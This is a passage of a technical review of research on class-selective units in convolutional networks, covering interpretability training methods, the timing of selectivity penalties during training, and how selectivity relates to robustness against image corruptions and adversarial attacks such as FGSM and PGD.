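Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained each filter to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as the head of a cat. They assigned each filter to the class that activated it most, which is the same as the preferred class in SI. Their loss for a filter is

$$\text{Loss}_f = -MI(X; T)$$

Here $X$ is the filter's set of feature maps, $T$ is a set of templates, and $MI$ is their mutual information. For feature maps with $n \times n$ positions, $T$ contains $n^2$ templates that each peak at a different position, plus a blank template for pictures of other classes. The loss is lowest when every feature map clearly fits one template. The filter should then respond at a single spot in pictures of its own class and not respond to other pictures.

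Zhang and colleagues applied this loss to the top convolutional layer of AlexNet and three VGG networks, and to a new convolutional layer they added above it. They took the other convolutional layers from networks already trained on ImageNet. They left out ResNets because their shortcut connections mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map.

Accuracy rose by 2 to 8 points when the networks had to tell six animals apart, but fell by up to 3 points when they only had to separate one animal from everything else. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training make later learning easier when there are several classes. But the added layer could also explain some of the gain, since the ordinary networks don't appear to have had one. The researchers report no robustness tests.

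*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, a 2019 follow-up, applies the same kind of filter loss to high convolutional layers, such as the top two.

### Class-specific gates

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, let the network learn which filters belong to which classes. They added a table $G$ of gates to the last convolutional layer, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pair of class and filter. During part of training, the network multiplies each filter's activation by its gate for the correct class. For a picture of a cat, only the filters assigned to cats get through. The full loss is

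$$\text{CE}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda_1\,\text{CE}(y, \hat{y}^G) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G \rVert_1, g)$$

The two CE terms are the cross-entropy without and with the gates. The last term penalises the total of all the gate values if it exceeds a limit $g$, which keeps each filter from belonging to many classes. In practice, the network uses the gates only in some training epochs (one in three for ResNet20) and never at test time, when the correct class is unknown.

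In ResNet20, each class ended up with about six of the 64 filters to itself, and the classes shared the remaining four or so. The filters became more class-specific, and their mutual information with their best class rose from 0.16 to 0.23 bits. That is still far below the 0.47 bits of a perfect detector, which would respond equally to every picture of one class and to nothing else.

The network came to depend on these filters. After Liang and colleagues removed the ones assigned to planes, it could no longer recognise planes, whereas an ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of filters that responded most to them. However, two attacks that alter a few pixels to cause an error succeeded 2% of the time against the gated network, compared with 14% and 15% against the ordinary one.

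### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, assigned units to concepts, such as "bed" or "person", which don't have to be classes in the task. They replaced one batch normalisation layer with a module that works in two steps. It first whitens the activations, which means giving each unit a mean of zero and a variance of one and removing the correlations between units. It then rotates the axes so that each chosen concept has its own axis, by maximising

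$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^T \psi(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^T Q = I$$

Here $\psi(x)$ is the whitened activation for picture $x$, $X_j$ is a set of $n_j$ example pictures of concept $j$, and $q_j$ is the column of the rotation matrix $Q$ that serves as the axis for that concept. Training updates the rotation once every 20 minibatches and otherwise optimizes ordinary classification.

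Chen and colleagues took networks already trained on Places, the collection of scene photographs, and trained them for one more epoch with the module added. They aligned three concepts at a time and averaged the results over different layers. The table shows some of their accuracies along with those from the other two methods.

| Method | Network and task | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with the method |
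|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | VGG-16, six animals | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | VGG-S, six animals | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | VGG-16, one animal against the rest | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| Liang and colleagues | ResNet152, six animals | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Liang and colleagues | ResNet18, ImageNet | 69.8% | 67.8% |
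| Chen and colleagues | ResNet18, Places | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet50, Places | 54.7% | 54.9% |

Liang and colleagues say their method doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by two points. Their gains are small enough to be due to chance.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rewarded SI directly, but several have tried to make units more specific by other means. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a penalty on the size of activations in the layer before the output, which made most neurons more class-specific. For example, one neuron in the original network responded to both feathers and sunsets, while one in the penalised network responded only to flamingo feathers.

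*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) assigns a small group of units to each concept and trains the group's overall activation to predict the concept's label, while also training the network on its main task. Concept whitening has also been used on data other than images. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) uses it in the second-to-last layer of a network that classifies materials.

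Two recent methods train networks without backpropagation, the usual way of passing error signals back through all the layers. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) assigns every neuron in every learned layer a fixed class, with the same number of neurons for each class. Tang, Qi and Yao (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, train each layer with its own local objective. Neurons with a single meaning emerged without any term that encouraged sparse activity. Their networks set an accuracy record among forward-forward methods, which train networks layer by layer, but that doesn't show that they match ordinary training.

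Organising a network's units does not always make them more selective. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) arranged the units of a vision transformer on a grid and encouraged neighbours to have similar weights. The units that mattered for a class became more concentrated, but individual units did not become more class-selective.

It is also possible to get clearer units without changing the network's answers at all. *EPIC* (2025) multiplies the last feature maps $Z$ by an invertible matrix $U$, chosen to make each channel show one thing, and then cancels it in the output layer's weights $A$:

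$$A\,\text{pool}(Z) = (AU^{-1})\,\text{pool}(UZ)$$

This works because average pooling over positions and the output layer are both linear, with no ReLU between them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) also modifies an already trained network, splitting a ResNet-50 channel that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers into one channel for each. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) makes units more class-specific in a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to re-express a model's activations, so the model's own units don't change.

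### Why the results differ

The methods change different layers. Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity in every hidden layer, while the filter loss and the gates affect only the top one or two. Early layers can't recognise most classes. When Chen and colleagues gave "airplane" an axis in the second layer of a network, the pictures that activated it most showed white or grey objects on a blue background. Rewarding class selectivity in such a layer favours crude cues like colour over the edges and textures that all classes need. But depth can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers also lowered it.

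Another difference is how units are divided among classes. SI doesn't depend on which class a unit prefers, so a layer in which every unit responds only to cats gets the maximum score. The cross-entropy loss discourages this, but the selectivity reward doesn't. The gates ensure that every class has filters, because a class with none would get no signal through and the network would fail on it whenever the gates were in use.

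Dividing units equally among classes still requires enough units. ResNet18 has only 64 feature maps in its narrowest layers, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. If each map responded to a single class, at least 136 classes would produce no response in those layers. The gate results fit this explanation. Accuracy was maintained with 64 filters for ten classes and with 2,048 for six, but fell on ImageNet, which had 512 filters for 1,000 classes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes a similar trade-off in toy models, where widening the layers reduced the number of neurons with several meanings but required more computation.

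The methods also optimise different things. The SI reward increases until a unit responds to only one class, so a unit that responds to cats, trucks and ships at three different levels is penalised for carrying information that helps the network. The gates allow classes to share filters. Concept whitening constrains only a few axes and leaves the others free to represent anything useful for the task. The rotation itself loses no information, although any ReLU after it acts on the new axes.

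These explanations are plausible, but no one appears to have tested them against each other. Measuring SI in the gated and interpretable networks would help, since they may be only slightly more selective than ordinary ones by that measure. If so, their results wouldn't conflict with those of Leavitt and Morcos. A more direct test would be to reward SI in the last convolutional layer alone, with and without assigning each class a fixed, equal share of units.

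## When during training do networks need selective units?

Most of the penalties and rewards in earlier experiments stayed constant throughout training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues varied the timing of the penalty to find out why networks develop selective units they can do without. They concluded that these units matter mainly at the very start of training.

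### How selectivity changes

The main experiments used ResNet-50, which has an initial convolutional layer followed by four groups of layers, called modules. Ranadive and colleagues number the modules 4 to 7 and call modules 4 to 6 early or intermediate. They trained ten networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs and measured SI after every epoch.

SI rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. Over the next three to five epochs, it fell quickly in modules 4 to 6 and levelled off, but it stayed high in module 7. The final averages were about 0.7 in module 7, 0.4 in module 6, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. Measurements taken every 1,000 minibatches of 128 pictures during the first epoch showed that SI had already risen after 2,000 minibatches, a fifth of the way through.

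Some of this rise may be sampling noise rather than class selectivity. On the validation set, noise alone gives a unit with no class preference an SI of about 0.19 if its standard deviation equals its mean, which is close to the final values in modules 4 and 5. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, the SI is 0.41. SI would therefore rise if units temporarily varied more relative to their mean, even if their class preferences stayed the same. Recomputing SI with shuffled class labels would show how much of the peak is noise.

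### Removing units at different stages

Ablation gives separate evidence that selective units matter early in training. At different points in training, Ranadive and colleagues zeroed more and more units in one module, starting with the most selective or in random order. Because networks are much less accurate after one epoch than after 90, the team rescaled accuracy at each epoch to run from 0 to 100.

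In modules 4 and 6, removing the most selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later. The effect was strongest in module 6 and unclear in module 5. Random removal did about the same damage at every stage, so the networks weren't simply more fragile early on.

However, removing random units did more damage than removing selective units in all three modules throughout training, even in the first epochs. The selective units mattered more early than late. In module 7, by contrast, removing selective units did more damage throughout, as one would expect so close to the output.

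### Penalties that start late or stop early

For the timing experiment, the team applied a strong penalty, α = −20, to modules 4 to 6 and left module 7 alone.

| When the penalty was on | Accuracy compared with an ordinary network |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onwards | Much lower, and still behind after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Nearly the same |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |

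Epoch 0 is the untrained network, so the first two rows can differ by as little as one epoch of penalty. Selectivity normally peaks during that epoch, but the penalty prevented this. Ranadive and colleagues infer that networks need selective units during the first epoch to train successfully.

The last row is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of that claim, because those networks missed the early peak in selectivity and still caught up. They may not have needed the peak, or selectivity may have risen late, after the penalty was turned off. Measuring SI after that point would distinguish these possibilities. In either case, lasting harm required a penalty that started at the very beginning of training and stayed on.

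One possible reason is that a network trained for an epoch already has useful filters. It can then satisfy the penalty with small changes, such as adding a constant to each feature map, and keep most of what it has learned. A network with random weights still has to learn useful filters while the penalty restricts what they can be. Nobody has tested this explanation.

A penalty from epoch 0 was also worse than a delayed one in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, but in these networks selectivity peaked early only in modules 6 and 7, not in modules 4 and 5. The penalty may have done harm by preventing the peak in module 6, or the harm may have had little to do with the peak. Penalising module 6 alone would help distinguish between these explanations.

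### Early rewards

Increasing selectivity early in training hurt performance, even though some early selectivity may help. When Ranadive and colleagues rewarded selectivity in modules 4 to 6 for the first four epochs, with α at 10 and 20, SI went close to 1 and the networks did much worse than ordinary ones. Weaker rewards, with α at 1 and 5, on all four modules also hurt, even when they lasted for only one early epoch.

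The team suggests that networks naturally learn about the right amount of selectivity, but the results could equally mean that any strong push on the units at the start of training does harm.

The researchers also counted how often each network predicted each class on the validation images, and averaged the counts for its five most common predictions. A perfectly accurate network would predict every class 50 times. In the first few epochs, networks penalized for selectivity and networks rewarded for it both concentrated their predictions on a few classes more than ordinary networks did. This may just reflect slow learning, since a network that can't yet tell most classes apart may mostly predict a few. Comparing networks at equal accuracy, instead of at the same epoch, would test this.

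### A nearly linear start

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the early peak occurs because a new network is nearly linear, meaning that its layers together do little more than compute weighted sums of the pixels. Information then passes through the layers without changing much. In a ResNet, skip connections help by adding the input of each block of layers to its output. If an early layer develops a crude class signal, such as a response to blue backgrounds that favours airplanes, later layers can pass it almost directly to the output.

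As training continues, the later layers learn better ways to recognise classes and no longer need these shortcuts. Selectivity in the earlier layers then falls, but not to zero. On this account, the selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from an earlier stage of training, when the network needed them. That would explain why removing them does so little damage and why penalising them late in training reduces accuracy so little.

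But linearity alone doesn't explain why class signals would be concentrated in single units, because the next layer in a purely linear network can use a weighted combination of units as easily as a single one. A stronger class signal spread over the whole layer might still raise the average SI, since every unit would vary somewhat with class.

#### What the similarity measure shows

The evidence for near-linearity comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing layers. Put the activations of two layers on the same pictures into tables $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, and subtract the mean of each column. The linear version of CKA is

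$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^T X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^T X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^T Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, it checks whether pictures that look alike to one layer also look alike to the other. CKA is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other.

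In six networks, CKA between module 4 and the later layers was high for the first few epochs and then dropped to a low level. This is only weak evidence for the proposed account.

The main problem is that CKA can be high even in networks that have learned nothing. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found a CKA of 0.99 between two ResNets with random weights, compared with 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. Two nearly identical photographs produce similar activations in almost any layer, so the pictures themselves give both networks the same pattern of similarities. Correcting for this lowered the random networks' score to 0.43. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, gives the same warning about early layers. High similarity between the layers of a barely trained ResNet-50 is therefore unsurprising,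 whether or not the network is close to linear.

CKA also depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted directions from a layer, starting with those in which activations varied least. It had to delete almost all of them before CKA showed a bigger difference from the original layer than it ordinarily shows between two training runs.

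CKA similarity also doesn't measure how linear the step between two layers is. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and the next layer copies them but multiplies one by 100. That step is linear, yet CKA between the layers is only 0.10. And because CKA ignores class labels, a high value can't show that the layers share information about class.

Other work gives better evidence that networks start by learning a roughly linear function. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) compared the outputs of networks during training with those of linear classifiers. In the first phase, a linear classifier could account for nearly all of the network's performance. This phase lasted until the network had learned nearly the best linear classifier available. The experiments used relatively small training steps to make the phase easier to see. *Neural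 networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes a related progression, in which networks first use simple statistics of the images and later use more complex ones. Neither result shows whether selective units implement the early solution.

#### Are the final selective units really remnants?

The remnant hypothesis predicts that units that are selective at the end of training were already selective during the peak, probably for the same classes. Ranadive and colleagues report averages for layers and modules, which can't test this because different units could be selective at different times.

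Leavitt and Morcos tracked preferred classes to find out whether rewarding selectivity locks units into the first class they happen to prefer. It didn't. Nearly every unit in ResNet18 and ResNet20 changed its preferred class at least once during training, with or without the reward. This is weak evidence against the idea of literal remnants, because a tiny change in a weakly selective unit's responses can switch its preferred class, and the switches may have happened before selectivity peaked. A proper test would follow only the most selective units from the peak to the end of training.

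### Does losing selectivity cause the harm?

A penalty of α = −20 is very large. An untrained network gives each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a probability of about 0.001, so its classification loss is about ln 1000, or 6.9. With an average SI of 0.3, the penalty adds 6. Lowering SI from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the total loss by 4, as much as raising the probability of the correct class from 0.001 to 0.055 on every image. The actual penalty was probably larger, because small minibatches inflate SI.

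The first updates may therefore have mainly lowered SI instead of improving classification. If so, a penalty on something unrelated to class might have done as much harm. The penalty from epoch 0 lowered training accuracy as well as validation accuracy, so these networks had trouble learning even the training pictures, as one would expect if the penalty disrupted training in general. The damage from early rewards is also consistent with general disruption.

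The penalty's size relative to the classification loss can't be the whole explanation. After a few epochs that loss is much lower, so the same α is relatively larger, yet it does less harm. The general account also requires networks to be especially easy to disrupt at the start. This is plausible, and is one reason many training schedules begin with a small learning rate and raise it gradually. CIFAR-10 also provides a counterexample. The initial classification loss there is ln 10, or 2.3, and with ResNet20's usual SI of 0.22, a penalty of α = −10 is worth nearly as much, at 2.2. Leavitt and Morcos applied it from the start and describe the effect on accuracy as minimal except at −30 and beyond. However, CIFAR-10 is a much easier task, and its minibatches contain every class, so the penalty is more precise there.

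#### A control penalty of equal size

A penalty with shuffled class labels would be a useful control for the Tiny ImageNet gain, but it wouldn't work in the ImageNet set-up. Most classes in an ImageNet minibatch have only one picture, so shuffling the labels would barely change the penalty.

Drawing each minibatch from 16 classes, with 16 pictures of each, would solve this. The real penalty would compute SI over those 16 classes, and the control would do the same after shuffling the labels. At every step, the training algorithm would rescale the control so that it pushed on the weights exactly as hard as the real penalty:

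$$g = g_{class} + \frac{\lVert g_{SI} \rVert}{\lVert g_{control} \rVert}\, g_{control}$$

Here $g_{class}$, $g_{SI}$ and $g_{control}$ are the gradients of the classification loss, the real penalty and the shuffled penalty, respectively. If networks need early class selectivity, applying the real penalty from epoch 0 should do clearly more harm than applying the shuffled one. If both do equal harm, the 2023 result comes from disrupting early training, regardless of what the penalty targets.

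The experiment shows only that the sensitive period ends somewhere in the first epoch. Starting the penalty at several points within that epoch, such as after 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 minibatches, would also help to locate the end more precisely. Gradually increasing the penalty over the same epoch would be an easy extra check for general disruption, since a gentle start should prevent most of it.

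### Why mild penalties from the start can help

Differences in the strength of the penalty mostly explain why these results seem to conflict with the accuracy gain on Tiny ImageNet, where the penalty acted from the first update. The table multiplies the size of each α by a typical SI for the network and compares the result with the classification loss of an untrained network.

| Network and dataset | α | Size of the penalty | Initial classification loss | Effect of a penalty from the start |
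|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | −1 | 0.35 | 5.3 | Accuracy up 2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | −3 | 1.05 | 5.3 | No clear change |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −1 | 0.3 | 6.9 | Little difference |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −5 | 1.5 | 6.9 | Worse than starting at epoch 5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −10 | 3 | 6.9 | Much worse than starting at epoch 5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −20 | 6 | 6.9 | Much worse than starting at epoch 5 |

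On both datasets, a mild penalty applied from the start of training did no harm, but stronger ones did. The new finding is that networks tolerate even a very strong penalty if it starts after the first epoch and is not applied to the last module.

Leavitt and Morcos had also tried raising α steadily from zero to its full value over the first five epochs. The results were much the same as with a constant α. Penalizing selectivity still improved ResNet18's accuracy, and rewarding selectivity still reduced it, though by slightly less. They inferred from the smaller reduction that rewarding selectivity harms accuracy partly by pushing the network towards poor solutions early in training.

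Epochs are a poor unit for comparing these experiments. One epoch of ImageNet in minibatches of 256 takes about 5,000 updates, while ResNet18's entire run on Tiny ImageNet took about 2,000. If the sensitive period depends on the number of updates, all of ResNet18's training may have fallen within it, yet the mild penalty still helped. This is some evidence that networks can learn with moderately less selectivity even early in training.

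### Critical periods in other work

Researchers had already found that early training can have a disproportionate effect on a network. In the best-known experiment, Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained networks first on degraded pictures and then on clear ones. Even after long training on the clear pictures, these networks never fully matched networks that had seen only clear ones. They called the early phase a critical learning period, after the periods in childhood when poor vision can do permanent damage.

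Regularisation also has a critical period. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) switched regularisers such as weight decay on or off partway through training, and found that they had most of their effect early and little near the end. Weight decay doesn't target selectivity, so a strong effect of timing doesn't by itself show that selectivity is special. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks without ReLU, where single units have no special status.

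The damage may also be less permanent than the term "critical period" suggests. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the original experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training networks on heavily pixelated pictures for up to 140 epochs and then on clear ones for 160. These networks ended up less accurate than networks that had seen only clear pictures, but most of the gap disappeared when Pawlak reset the learning rate to its starting value at the switch. Without the reset, the learning rate shrinks by 3% per epoch and is only 1.4% of its starting value after 140 epochs, so much of the lasting damage came from training steps that were too small for the networks to relearn.

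This may help explain why the ImageNet networks recovered after a four-epoch penalty. Standard ImageNet schedules keep the learning rate high for about the first 30 epochs, which would give the networks plenty of time to relearn. Switching the penalty off at epoch 40 or 70 instead, with and without a reset, would show whether the harm ever becomes permanent.

*One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier studies showed that critical periods come early in training but did not identify the epoch. It offers a method for finding these periods during training, so that computationally intensive techniques can be dropped once the period is over.

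*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) tests how the timing of a penalty changes its effect. The penalty discourages the model from learning a shortcut that makes it rely less on the video. The penalty started before the shortcut appeared, as it appeared, or after it was established, and always lasted the same number of steps. The early penalty reduced the shortcut score to 0.60, while the late one left it between about 0.78 and 0.88. The early penalty worked best here because the aim was to stop the model from learning something. Applied to selectivity, the same design would compare penalties over epochs 0 to 4, 5 to 9 and 10 to 14, each followed by equally long training without one.

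No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the selectivity experiment or tried it on transformers. The closest is *IRIS* (2026), which tracked selectivity for edge orientation while a large vision transformer was trained. The earlier layers became the most orientation-selective very early in training, while the deeper layers gradually lost orientation selectivity. In ResNet-50, by contrast, early layers lose most of their class selectivity after the first epoch. Together, the two patterns would fit a network whose early layers come to represent simple features and whose later layers represent classes, but they come from very different networks, and *IRIS* didn't change selectivity to test its effects.

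## Are less selective networks more robust to altered images?

A network can do well on clean test pictures and still fail on blurred, noisy or deliberately manipulated ones. In their second study, published in October 2020 and revised in March 2021, Leavitt and Morcos used the selectivity penalty and reward to test whether class selectivity affects this kind of robustness. Less selective networks were more robust to natural corruptions, such as blur and noise, which are not designed to fool a network. However, they were less robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make one particular network fail.

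### Natural corruptions

The tests used Tiny ImageNetC and CIFAR10C, which contain corrupted pictures from the same classes as Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNetC has 15 types of corruption and CIFAR10C has 19, each at five levels of severity. Averaged over all types and levels, ResNet18 classified 13.5% of the corrupted pictures correctly with no penalty on selectivity and 17% with a penalty of α = −2, while rewarding selectivity made networks more vulnerable to corruption.

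The penalty helped with all 15 types of corruption in ResNet18, 14 of 15 in ResNet50 and 14 of 19 in ResNet20. These aren't independent tests, because the sets include several similar kinds of blur and several of noise. Correct answers rose by about a quarter, a large relative gain, but ResNet18 still got 83% of the corrupted pictures wrong. Some of those errors may have little to do with corruption. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), an earlier workshop version, points out that Tiny ImageNetC uses different photographs from the Tiny ImageNet test set, and that these may differ from the training pictures in other ways.

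The penalty also raised ResNet18's accuracy on clean pictures, so part of the gain could come from a better classifier. To control for this, Leavitt and Morcos divided each network's accuracy on corrupted pictures by its accuracy on clean ones. The clean accuracies from their first study allow a rough estimate of this ratio. It is 13.5/51.57, or 0.26, without the penalty and about 0.32 with it, even using the highest clean accuracy at any α, 53.60%. If the ratio had stayed at 0.26, accuracy on corrupted pictures would have risen only to about 14%.

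In the workshop version, this adjustment cut the number of corruption types on which accuracy improved from 15 to 12 for ResNet18 and from 19 to 15 for ResNet20. The adjustment is crude because the two accuracies may not rise in proportion. ResNet20 offers a clearer comparison because the penalty never improved its accuracy on clean pictures. It still did better on most types of corrupted picture, so clean accuracy can't explain the whole effect.

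It is less clear that lower class selectivity is the cause. The penalty also makes units respond more steadily in general, which could protect against corruption. The shuffled-label control would separate the two explanations here too.

Selectivity made no difference to accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs ("natural adversarial examples") chosen because a standard classifier got them wrong. These photographs are often hard to classify because the setting or viewpoint is unusual, so a network that classifies blurred images well has no obvious advantage. Accuracy on them also tends to be very low, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

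### Adversarial attacks

Leavitt and Morcos used two attacks that exploit the network's gradients. The simpler one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes a picture $x$ with correct class $y$ in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, the attack's budget $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss.

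A small budget can raise the loss a lot because a picture has so many values. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 64 × 64 pixels and three colours, or 12,288 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and the loss has a slope of 0.01 with respect to each. A budget of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital picture, can then raise the loss by about 12,288 × 0.01/255, or 0.48. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the loss by only 0.004.

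The slopes themselves change as the picture changes, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The function $\Pi$ moves any value that has gone over budget back to the limit.

Under both attacks, in both ResNet18 and ResNet20, the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy. The abstract and graphs support this result, although one sentence in the full paper's results section has it backwards. Higher clean accuracy can't be the reason, because networks with a strong selectivity reward start out less accurate and must lose less accuracy under attack to end up ahead.

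Low accuracy could be part of the explanation, though. A network that has learned few useful features has little for an attack to exploit, and no attack can change the output of a network that gives every picture the same answer. Comparing each rewarded network with an ordinary one whose training stopped early, at the same clean accuracy, would help test this. The comparison between penalised and unpenalised ResNet20 avoids most of this problem, because a moderate penalty leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

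### How strong were the attacks?

A failed attack doesn't show that a network is robust, since a better attack might succeed. The PGD settings are a concern because Leavitt and Morcos let each pixel value change by up to 16/255 but used a step size of only 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, PGD needs about 627 steps to reach that limit. The only step count in the text is 40, for the analysis of dimensionality, and 40 steps can change a value by at most 0.004, or about 1/255. The paper doesn't state the maximum number of steps in the accuracy tests.

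More typical settings use far larger steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran PGD for 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, so four steps are enough to reach the limit. With a budget of 16/255, each step would be about 157 times as large as those in the selectivity study.

If the accuracy tests used a similar number of steps to the dimensionality analysis, the PGD results apply to changes of about 1/255. This is still a meaningful test. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compares 144 image classifiers using changes of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, because larger changes can push so many models towards 0% accuracy that the differences between them disappear. But the PGD results would not show robustness to changes of 16/255. At that size, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025)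 reports 0% accuracy for two types of CIFAR-10 network that had been specially trained to resist attacks. Networks with only a selectivity reward would probably do no better.

Researchers now usually test robustness with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack, which works without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy under attack than previously reported in all but one case, often by over 10 percentage points. The full selectivity study doesn't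 use AutoAttack, which appeared several months before it.

Its gradient-free attack is especially relevant because a network can seem robust when its gradients are tiny or misleading, which leaves an attack like PGD with no good direction to follow. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this problem, called gradient masking, and didn't attribute their result to it. A common sign of masking is that FGSM does more damage than PGD with the same budget, but that comparison is informative only if PGD takes enough steps to use its budget.

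Masking is also a particular concern in selective networks because silent ReLU units pass back no gradient, leaving the attack without information on how to activate them. The more units are silent, the more image changes PGD can miss that could cause a wrong answer. Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven models with a first stage inspired by the visual cortex because masking or altered gradients kept AutoAttack from running on them. They suspect that earlier work overestimated the robustness of those models. The selectivity result may have the same problem, and running Square Attack on the original networks would be an easy way to check.

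### Why the effects might run in opposite directions

Spreading information over many units can protect against random disturbances but also make a coordinated attack easier. Suppose the next layer detects a class from either one selective unit or a weighted sum of 100 unselective ones, and an altered image changes every unit's activation by 0.1.

| | One selective unit | 100 unselective units |
|---|---|---|
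| Class signal in each unit | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weight on each unit | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total class signal | 1 | 2 |
| Typical error if disturbances are random | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Error if all disturbances push the same way | 0.1 | 1 |

With random disturbances, the signal is 20 times the error for the group and 10 times for the single unit. When an attack pushes all the units in the same direction, the ratio stays at 10 for the single unit but drops to 2 for the group. The example assumes that one small change to the picture can push all 100 units at once, which may not be true of a real network.

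Similarly, Leavitt and Morcos argue that units in less selective networks take part more consistently in processing each picture, which makes these networks easier to attack. They support this with measurements of the networks' gradients and dimensionality.

#### Sensitivity of the output

The input-output Jacobian is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every pixel value:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}$$

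If the entries of a network's input-output Jacobian are large, a small change to the image can change the output a lot. In both ResNet18 and ResNet20, more selective networks had smaller Jacobians, which fits their greater resistance to attack.

The size of the Jacobian isn't a direct measure of robustness, however, because it depends on the scale of the outputs. Let $m$ be the correct class's lead over its closest rival. If the slopes stay roughly constant over a small change, an attack succeeds once its budget exceeds

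$$\epsilon^* \approx \frac{m}{\lVert \nabla_x m \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the sizes of all the slopes of $m$. With a lead of 2 and a total slope of 200, the attack needs a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Halving all the outputs halves the lead and the Jacobian, but the attack needs the same budget as before. Networks with a strong selectivity reward are less accurate and may also be less confident, so they could have small Jacobians without being any harder to fool. Comparing $\epsilon^*$ across networks would deal with this.

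#### Variation in the gradients

Leavitt and Morcos also measured each hidden unit's input gradient, which is how sensitive the unit is to small changes in the picture. This gradient varied less in less selective networks, both from picture to picture for the same unit and from unit to unit, so an attacker could rely on more units to pass on a change.

A constant shift could produce much the same pattern, for example in a simple ReLU unit whose gradient has a size of 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive.

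| Share of pictures that activate the unit | Mean size of gradient | Standard deviation relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Adding a constant before ReLU lowers SI and also makes the unit active for more images, so its average gradient grows and varies less. In a convolutional network, the same can happen at individual positions of a feature map, even if the map as a whole is never completely inactive. The gradient results could therefore reflect how often ReLU is active instead of how widely the network spreads class information. Leavitt and Morcos could separate these explanations by recording the share of active positions and comparing networks in which that share is equal.

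#### Dimensionality

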